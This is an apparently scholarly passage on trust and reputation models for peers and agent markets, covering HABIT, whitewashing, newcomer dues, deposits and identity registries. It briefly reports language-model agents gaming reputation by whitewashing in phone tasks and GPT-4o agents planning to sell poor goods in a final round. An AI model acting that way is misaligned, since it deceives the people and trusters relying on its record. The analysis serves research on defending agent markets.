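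The same formula handles unreliable witnesses, and like BLADE, HABIT can learn from a witness that consistently reports the opposite of the truth. Suppose the truster knows two peers. The first succeeded nine times in ten for the truster, but a witness reported one success and nine failures. The second succeeded once in ten, and the witness reported nine successes and one failure. The witness now reports five successes out of five for a third peer. That report is likely if the third peer resembles the second and very unlikely if it resembles the first, so trust in the third peer falls from 0.50 to 0.26.

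A truster can also treat newcomers as a group of their own. Teacy and colleagues suggest grouping peers by their number of recorded dealings and learning how reliable those with short records are. If 18 of the last 30 first jobs went well, pooling them in the beta formula gives a base rate of 0.59. Honest newcomers then lose trust only in proportion to how many newcomers are bad, including cheats that return under new names.

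### HABIT in simulation and on web servers

In the 2012 simulations, trusters estimated how much they would gain from a peer they had never dealt with. Teacy and colleagues compared three versions of HABIT with BLADE and with a baseline truster that ignored all evidence. When the only evidence was the behaviour of other peers, all versions of HABIT beat the baseline if peers were similar, and did no worse than it if they were not. BLADE could do no better than the baseline because it does not use other peers' behaviour to predict a stranger's.

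Tests with a witness were a fairer comparison. When the witness was perfectly reliable, HABIT was at least as accurate as BLADE and became more accurate as evidence accumulated, with error as low as half of BLADE's. This is because HABIT compares the overall patterns of the witness and the truster, so it can learn from a witness that correctly describes a peer as erratic. BLADE relies on a link between their individual outcomes, which is hard to detect when a peer behaves erratically.

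When half of the witness's reported outcomes were random, BLADE gained nothing from the reports, while HABIT still improved with enough data. When all were random, one version of HABIT did worse than the truster that ignored the evidence. This happened when the witness had reported few outcomes about known peers but 148 about the new one, and the truster had no initial reason to doubt a confident report. Starting HABIT with the assumption that witness reports are uninformative avoided the error but slowed its learning from good witnesses.

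Teacy and colleagues also measured the response times of 50 news websites from four computers, three at the University of Southampton and one on a rural connection in Ireland. One Southampton computer acted as the truster and the other three as witnesses. Knowing how other servers behaved reduced the error in predicting an unfamiliar server's response time. Reports from Ireland reduced the error further in one version of HABIT, and reports from another Southampton computer brought it close to zero.

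The near-perfect result reflects the data as much as the model, because most servers' response times hardly varied and the Southampton computers shared a network. The servers also had no reason to deceive anyone. All 50 belonged to one group, so the test showed that a truster can learn from a population of peers, but not that it can pick out useful groups by their features.

### Good members of a bad group

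The most direct objection to judging peers by group is that it misjudges members that differ from the rest. Suppose a quarter of uncertified carriers succeed 90% of the time and the others 10%. The group average is 0.3, so every new member starts with a base rate of 0.3. A good uncertified carrier then needs more than five successes in a row to overtake a certified carrier with a base rate of 0.8 and no record.

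The usual reply is that direct evidence soon outweighs the group's record. A better reply, based on HABIT, is that a truster that knows how much the group's members vary can give more credit for a first success. In this group, a carrier that succeeds once has a 75% chance of being one of the good carriers, so its trust should rise from 0.3 to 0.70. The beta formula with a base rate of 0.3 raises it only to 0.53. Neither method helps a good carrier until someone gives it a first job.

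Sharing stereotypes makes that harder, because trusters that all use the same unfavorable prediction will all turn a good carrier down. If each truster formed its own view, the carrier might find one that happened to rate its group well.

A prediction can also be accurate on average but unfair to individuals. A person judged by where they were born cannot change that fact, whereas a carrier without a certificate can earn one. One of the example stereotypes in *Trust beyond reputation* concerns women from a particular country. A designer can leave out such features, but that may not be enough if another feature, such as an address, carries much the same information.

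### Groups that nobody hires

If a truster overrates a group, it hires members, sees them fail and lowers its estimate. An estimate that is too low can persist, like the wrong rules in the decision trees, because the truster stops hiring members. Suppose 50 groups all succeed 80% of the time, and a truster tries each one twice. On average, two of the groups will fail both times. The truster's trust in those groups drops to 0.25, and if it always picks the most trusted peer, it will never hire from them again.

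The standard remedy is exploration, in which the truster sometimes picks a peer without the best score, as in EigenTrust. This can be slow. If the alternative peers have a trust of 0.7, a group that has been unlucky twice needs about 18 more dealings at its true success rate to catch up. If the truster gives the group one job in twenty, that takes about 360 jobs, and if the group is in fact bad, most of the jobs it gets will fail.

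Trying an unknown peer is less risky if the truster can limit its losses. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011), in *Trust decision-making in multi-agent systems*, combine trust with controls such as explicit incentives and monitoring, so that trusters can risk a first interaction when trust is low. Suppose a job gains the truster 10 dollars if it succeeds and loses it 10 if it fails. If the truster's trust in the peer, treated as the probability of success, is 0.3, it would lose 4 dollars on average. If monitoring costs 50 cents and catches failures early enough to limit the loss from a failure to 3 dollars, the same job brings an average gain of 40 cents, so the truster can test whether its low estimate is right without expecting to lose money.

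A low estimate can also change how peers behave. Şensoy, Cohen and colleagues (2014) studied stereotypes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. One player's bias could give others a reason to cheat, and even a bias on one side could determine how much the players came to trust each other. When others do cheat, the biased player's record appears to confirm the stereotype. Exploration alone would not reveal the mistake, because the peer does cheat the biased player.

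Not every group judgement has this effect. *Does judging people by their group's reputation stabilize cooperation?* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds in a mathematical model that stereotyping can stabilise cooperation if it is common enough. The stereotypes in this model apply to patterns of behaviour instead of fixed group labels. A player can therefore escape a bad reputation by acting differently, which a member of a fixed group cannot do.

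### Features that predict by accident

With a short list of known peers and many features, some feature will probably fit by chance. In the list of six carriers, the certificate perfectly separates the three trusted ones from the three others. A feature assigned by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing the same, in one direction or the other. With 20 such features, there would be a 47% chance that at least one separated the carriers perfectly, and the tree could then pick it instead of the certificate.

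A feature that matches peers' past behaviour only by coincidence also has a high information gain, so choosing features by information gain does not rule out such coincidences. To guard against them, a truster can test a rule on peers that it left out when it learned the rule, or require a minimum number of peers in each group. HABIT reduces the problem by letting a group influence an estimate only as far as the evidence supports. It does not search for features itself, and Teacy and colleagues leave the choice of groups to the designer or to a separate clustering method.

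Burnett and colleagues report that stereotyping can also help agents detect unwanted biases in the opinions they receive. For example, a truster could record how far a witness's reports differ from its own experience and train a tree to predict the differences from the carriers' features. If the witness is accurate about most carriers but always rates those from one company 0.3 too low, the tree will split on the company, and the truster can correct those reports. The truster needs its own experience with that company's carriers to do this, which it will not have if it has been avoiding them.

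Language-model agents have several visible features that might predict reliability, such as the underlying model, the scaffold, the tools and the developer. Many agents share the same few models, so a platform could quickly learn a base rate for each model. But the model alone is not enough, because the best scaffold for the same model differed between apps in the AppWorld results. A base rate for each combination of model and scaffold would capture this, but each group would contain far fewer agents. Agents in the same group also fail in the same ways. If a developer changes a model, every agent that runs on it may change on the same day, which would make a record built from a thousand of them outdated.

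## Peers that discard a bad record and return

A peer without a record may be new to the network, or it may be a whitewasher, a peer that has dropped a bad record and come back under another name. Limiting how many identities one party can run at once hinders a Sybil attack but does not stop whitewashing, which requires only one identity at a time.

Under the beta formula, a peer with $r$ successes and $s$ failures has a trust of $(r+2a)/(r+s+2)$, and a newcomer has the base rate $a$. If identities are free, the peer gains by starting again as soon as

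$$\frac{r}{r+s}<a$$

With a base rate of 0.5, a peer can raise its trust by returning under a new name once its failures outnumber its successes. A higher base rate gives peers with better records the same incentive. If newcomers start at 0.8, a peer that has succeeded in seven of ten jobs can raise its trust from 0.72 to 0.80 by changing its name.

When a new identity has a price, a peer benefits from switching only if the extra trust is worth more than that price. It could instead repair its old record, but with 2 successes and 8 failures, it would need six successful interactions in a row to raise its trust score from 0.25 back to 0.5.

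Some peers cheat by never building a record. In the file-sharing system BitTorrent, peers occasionally send data to others that have given them nothing, which helps newcomers get started. Typpi's *Game theory in peer-to-peer networks* describes BitThief, a program that never announces the pieces it has downloaded and so always looks like a newcomer. It can download entire files without uploading anything.

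### Newcomers who pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names freely. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each period, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, new players replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the existing ones. Everyone can see each name's past actions, but no one can tell a player who has changed names from a new arrival.

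With permanent names, a simple rule discourages cheating. Players cheat anyone who broke the rule in the last period and cooperate with everyone else. A player that breaks the rule gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next period, so breaking it benefits only players that are likely to leave before then. With free names this rule fails, because a player that breaks it can return under a new name and the others will cooperate with it as a newcomer.

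Players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating. Nobody would then want to cheat, but one malicious player or one mistyped key would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore looked for rules that survive occasional mistakes in a large population. In their solution, newcomers pay dues: they cooperate with established players, who cheat them in some periods. A player that cheats and changes its name has to pay dues again and cannot collect them from others. In a period when veterans collect dues, this costs it $2-\alpha$ on average. The player is still around to pay with probability $1-\alpha$, so cheating stops being profitable if veterans collect dues with a probability of at least

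$$q=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

Each time a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so together they lose 1. Averaged over all players, the loss per period is $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. The table leaves out the effect of mistakes.

| Players replaced each period | Periods in which veterans collect dues | Average payoff (full cooperation = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.995 |
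| 10% | 58% | 0.947 |
| 25% | 76% | 0.857 |

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other rule does noticeably better in a large population where mistakes are rare but never absent. Under any rule, veterans must expect to earn more than newcomers, or some players will cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans. Starting newcomers on small deals also creates a gap, but it wastes more because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. Punishing newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated would spare most of them in a small group, but in a large one somebody cheats, if only by mistake, in almost every period.

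Newcomers to real markets face milder disadvantages. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer immediately. When people trade playing cards online, the one without a reputation has to send their card first.

When players stay for a long time, each loses in total only about half of what it would earn from one honest exchange. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) uses a different model, in which users vary in their willingness to contribute, and also finds that penalising all newcomers does much harm only when turnover is high. A network full of agents that exist for a single task would have very high turnover.

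### Letting recent strangers set the policy

In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005), Feldman and Chuang calculated how generous peers can be to strangers without losing to whitewashers, which never help anyone and constantly change names. The rest of the population are discriminators, which help peers with a good reputation and help strangers with probability $p$. Discriminators can win only if $p$ is below one half.

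The limit of one half on generosity depends on the model's assumption that half of the discriminators begin with a good reputation, so it is not a general rule. If nine tenths began with one, the same equations would put the limit at 0.9. In this model, a discriminator also loses its good reputation when it refuses a stranger, even if the stranger was a whitewasher.

A fixed policy will be too generous when most strangers are whitewashers and too harsh when most are honest. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) proposed an adaptive policy, in which a peer helps a stranger with a probability equal to the number of services strangers have recently provided divided by the number they have consumed. The peer stores only this ratio and treats it as if it came from ten services. If the ratio starts at 1 and five strangers in a row take a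 service, it falls to 0.45. If the next stranger provides a service, it rises to 0.60.

A 2004 simulation tested the policy, normally with 100 peers and 1,000 rounds. In each round, every peer requested one service and received one request. A service was worth 7 to the recipient and cost the provider 1. A third of the peers began by always helping, a third by never helping, and a third by helping each peer according to how much that peer had given and taken. Peers could switch to a strategy that seemed to score better. Peers that never helped took a new name after every transaction.

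Helping all strangers destroyed cooperation. Refusing all strangers worked when every peer could see all records, but failed when each saw only its own dealings. In that case, two cooperative peers refused each other at their first meeting and never built a record. Refusing all strangers also failed with shared records if no peers started out always helping. The adaptive policy did as well as refusing all strangers with shared records until about a tenth of the peers were leaving each round, and it did much better with private records.

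These results depend on newcomers being able to contribute before they receive anything. They can in file sharing, but not in a market where they only sell and nobody hires them.

### Who pays for a learned base rate

The adaptive policy is a simple way to learn a base rate for newcomers, which HABIT also learns. If 60% of newcomers are whitewashers, who succeed 20% of the time, and the rest succeed 90% of the time, the learned base rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. Trusters who value a successful job at 100 dollars and pay in proportion to trust would then pay each newcomer 48 dollars for its first job.

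| Newcomer | Share | Pay for first job | Pay if trusters knew its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 48 | 90 |
| Whitewasher | 60% | 48 | 20 |

The trusters break even on average, so the whitewashers' gains come entirely from the honest newcomers. Each honest newcomer loses 42 dollars and each whitewasher gains 28. Among 100 newcomers, the honest ones lose 1,680 dollars in total, and the whitewashers gain the same amount.

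A few whitewashers can lower the starting trust of many honest newcomers. If two honest agents join every day and the same three whitewashers return every day under new names, 60% of newcomers are whitewashers. After 100 days, those three have lowered the starting trust of 200 honest agents.

Learning the rate doesn't remove the incentive to whitewash. As long as some newcomers are honest, the learned rate is above the whitewashers' success rate, so whitewashers still gain from a free new name. Friedman and Resnick set dues at the level needed to deter whitewashing, whereas a learned rate only reflects the average newcomer. A learned rate may also drive away honest newcomers instead of whitewashers. If half of the honest newcomers decide 48 dollars is too little and stay away, the rate falls to 0.38.

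Honest newcomers recover faster if the truster knows that there are two kinds of newcomers. Trust in them then rises to 0.73 after one success and 0.85 after two. Most whitewashers fail their first job, which lowers trust in them to 0.25, but they can discard that record and return at 0.48.

### Entry fees and deposits

A system can deter whitewashers, peers that discard a bad record and return, by charging an explicit entry fee. Feldman and Chuang calculated how high the fee must be when peers start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last move. In their example, a peer gets 5 for cheating a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one. Before fees, a whitewasher therefore gets 2 more per round than an honest peer, and the fee must exceed $2/w$, where $w$ is the probability of another round. With $w=0.9$, the minimum fee is about 2.2.

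A fee that stops whitewashing also makes a new name more valuable. In the example above, a new name raises a whitewasher's pay from 20 dollars to 48, so a fee of 30 dollars exceeds the gain if each name lasts for one job. But if the fee drove all the whitewashers away, the learned base rate would rise to 0.9 and a new name would be worth 70 dollars. The market therefore has to base the fee on the trust newcomers will have once the whitewashers are gone.

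Friedman and Resnick's main objection is that no single fee suits everyone. Suppose a poor player values a dollar as much as one unit of payoff, and a rich player values it at a hundredth of a unit. Cheating gains either of them 1 unit, so a fee must exceed 100 dollars to deter the rich player. If players stay for ten periods on average, the poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 units in total, will not join. Dividing the fees among the players would return the money on average, but those who leave early would still lose, and others would stay just to collect.

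A refundable deposit costs honest agents less than a fee, but some authority has to decide when an agent forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because internet users often distrusted central authorities. Tomašev and colleagues accept such an authority in their 2025 proposal for agent markets. An agent would pay a deposit into escrow before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

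The overseer's mistakes would cost honest agents money. Suppose the deposit is 70 dollars, an honest agent fails at one job in ten, and the overseer wrongly blames it for one failure in ten. The agent then loses 70 cents per job on average.

### One name per owner

If nobody could get a second name, newcomers would not have to be treated worse because of whitewashers. Friedman and Resnick propose *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*. An intermediary would issue each person only one for each social arena, such as an auction site or a group of support forums. Players could still use ordinary names, but others would cheat them, so everyone would choose the once-in-a-lifetime identifiers.

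The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the procedure to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside:

1. The player writes a new name on a sheet of paper and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper.
2. The player signs the outside with their real signature.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has not had a name before and signs the envelope without opening it.
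4. The signature goes through to the sheet, which the player takes out and uses as proof.

A *blind signature*, a cryptographic technique, does the same electronically. The intermediary might still guess who owns a name if it appears immediately after a request, so players should wait a random time before using it. A cheat could also get more names by borrowing other people's real identities. Someone also has to decide how large an arena is. A bad record follows its owner further in a large arena, but so does information that people may want to keep separate, such as their membership of an Alcoholics Anonymous group.

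Tomašev and colleagues would give up this privacy to gain accountability. Each agent, including those created by other agents, would have a permanent cryptographic identifier in a central directory, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. After a breach of trust, the market could revoke the agent's credentials, freeze its deposit and mark its past transactions for investigation.

This design would work against whitewashing only if the bad record also counted against the owner's other agents. Otherwise, the owner could register a new agent under the same legal name. An owner might also set up a new company, which costs more than a new account but may be worth it for a large fraud. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the design.

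### Forged features

Judging newcomers by the peers they resemble would avoid penalizing honest newcomers that resemble trusted peers, but a returning peer can choose which peers to resemble. In the earlier example, the base rate was 0.3 for uncertified carriers and 0.8 for certified ones. If nobody checks certificates, an uncertified carrier with a bad record can return, claim to be certified, and start at 0.8. A returning peer may also bring a short record in an easy task, like the whitewasher that won Xia and Wang's phone tasks with a new identity and eight note-taking episodes.

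Forgers lower the base rate of the group they copy. If ten genuine certified carriers succeed 80% of the time and five forgers succeed 20% of the time, the group's base rate falls from 80% to 60%. A truster that shares its stereotypes also shows forgers which features to copy.

A truster should therefore rely on features that are hard to fake, such as a certificate it can verify with the issuer. An agent's own description of its role or model is weak evidence unless a false description would disadvantage the agent. In Tomašev and colleagues' market, an agent's registered role would determine which tools and data it could use, so a cheat that registered a false role might not get the access it wanted.

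### Recognising a peer that returns

A truster can also use similarity to connect a new name with an old one. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest, but did not test, treating identity as another part of the context space. They describe each agent by several properties and give more weight to outcomes from agents similar to the one being judged. A peer that returned under a new name with the same properties would then still be judged partly on its bad record. They recommend this where no platform can enforce unique identities, and suggest running it alongside an ordinary trust model in more secure networks.

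Weighting the old record by similarity can punish innocent newcomers, however. Suppose an old peer had 20 successes and 80 failures, and the truster thinks there is a 10% chance that a newcomer is the same peer. Counting the old outcomes at a weight of 0.1 gives the newcomer 2 successes and 8 failures, and a trust of 0.25. But there is a 90% chance that none of those failures were its own. If $\pi$ is the probability that the two are the same peer, the truster should average the two possibilities:

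$$\text{trust}=\pi\,t_{\text{old}}+(1-\pi)\,a$$

With a base rate of 0.5, this gives 0.47.

To estimate $\pi$, a truster could compare behaviour, such as working hours, prices, wording and typical mistakes. Suppose a program recognises 90% of whitewashers this way and wrongly flags 5% of honest newcomers. Both rates are invented. With the same mix of newcomers as before, the results per 100 are:

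| Newcomers | Whitewashers | Honest | Learned base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 40 | 0.48 |
| Flagged | 54 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 38 | 0.80 |

Most honest newcomers would benefit greatly, but the two that the program flags by mistake would be worse off. If only 5 newcomers in 100 were whitewashers, however, about half of those flagged would be honest. Recognising whitewashers by their behaviour is therefore most useful when whitewashing is common, and a truster that does so should offer flagged newcomers a small trial job rather than ban them.

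Language-model agents are hard to identify by their habits, because agents with different owners may run on the same model and behave similarly. The program might then conclude that they belong to the same owner. A whitewasher could also change its agent's habits by switching to another model.

### Good records that no longer fit

The opposite problem arises when an identity has a good record that its current owner did not earn. If a seller with 98 successes and no failures sells its account to a cheat, the beta formula gives the cheat a trust of 0.99. The cheat can then commit 98 frauds before its trust falls to 0.5, the value for a stranger. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, it takes 14 frauds.

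Feldman and colleagues simulated good peers that turn bad, which they say also covers stolen identities. When peers kept their full histories, cooperation lasted about 600 rounds, until one peer used its good record to exploit others. The rest copied its successful strategy, and cooperation collapsed. With short histories, peers quickly detected such traitors and cooperation stayed high.

Trade in names has some benefits. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis, who found that selling names to less skilled owners makes reputations less informative but not worthless. He also found that a seller that can privately sell its name when it leaves has a reason to stay honest until then. That would help with sellers like the GPT-4o agents that all planned to sell poor goods in the final round, but it harms buyers who trust the name after the sale.

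Tomašev and colleagues propose a register of legal owners. Trusters could use such a register to see when an agent gets a new owner, and then give its old record less weight. The register would not show a sale of the whole company that owns the agent, because the legal owner stays the same.

A language-model agent can change completely without being sold, because its owner may replace the model, the scaffold or the tools and keep the name. The old record is then evidence about a similar agent rather than the current one. A truster could treat each version as a separate context and give outcomes from the old version a lower weight. Suppose an agent has 80 successes and 20 failures, and the truster sets this weight to 0.1 after the model changes. Trust falls only from 0.79 to 0.75, but the new version's results now affect it much more. If the new version fails five times in a row, trust drops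 to 0.53, compared with 0.76 if the old record still counted in full.

This remedy gives bad agents another way to whitewash. An agent with 2 successes and 8 failures has a trust of 0.25. If it announces a new version and the truster applies the same weight of 0.1 to its old record, its trust rises to 0.40 without any new successes. The truster can prevent this by letting an update lower trust but never raise it. Developers who have repaired a bad agent must then show it through new work or an independent test.

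The truster also has to find out that the agent has changed, and an owner with a good record has little reason to announce it. *Attestation*, a signed statement from a trusted party about which software an agent runs, could reveal the change if the signer checked the software each time the agent started a job, but it would not show whether the new version was better or worse. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to pass robustness tests before they enter a market and to repeat them as the tests improve. A change of model would be another good reason to repeat them.
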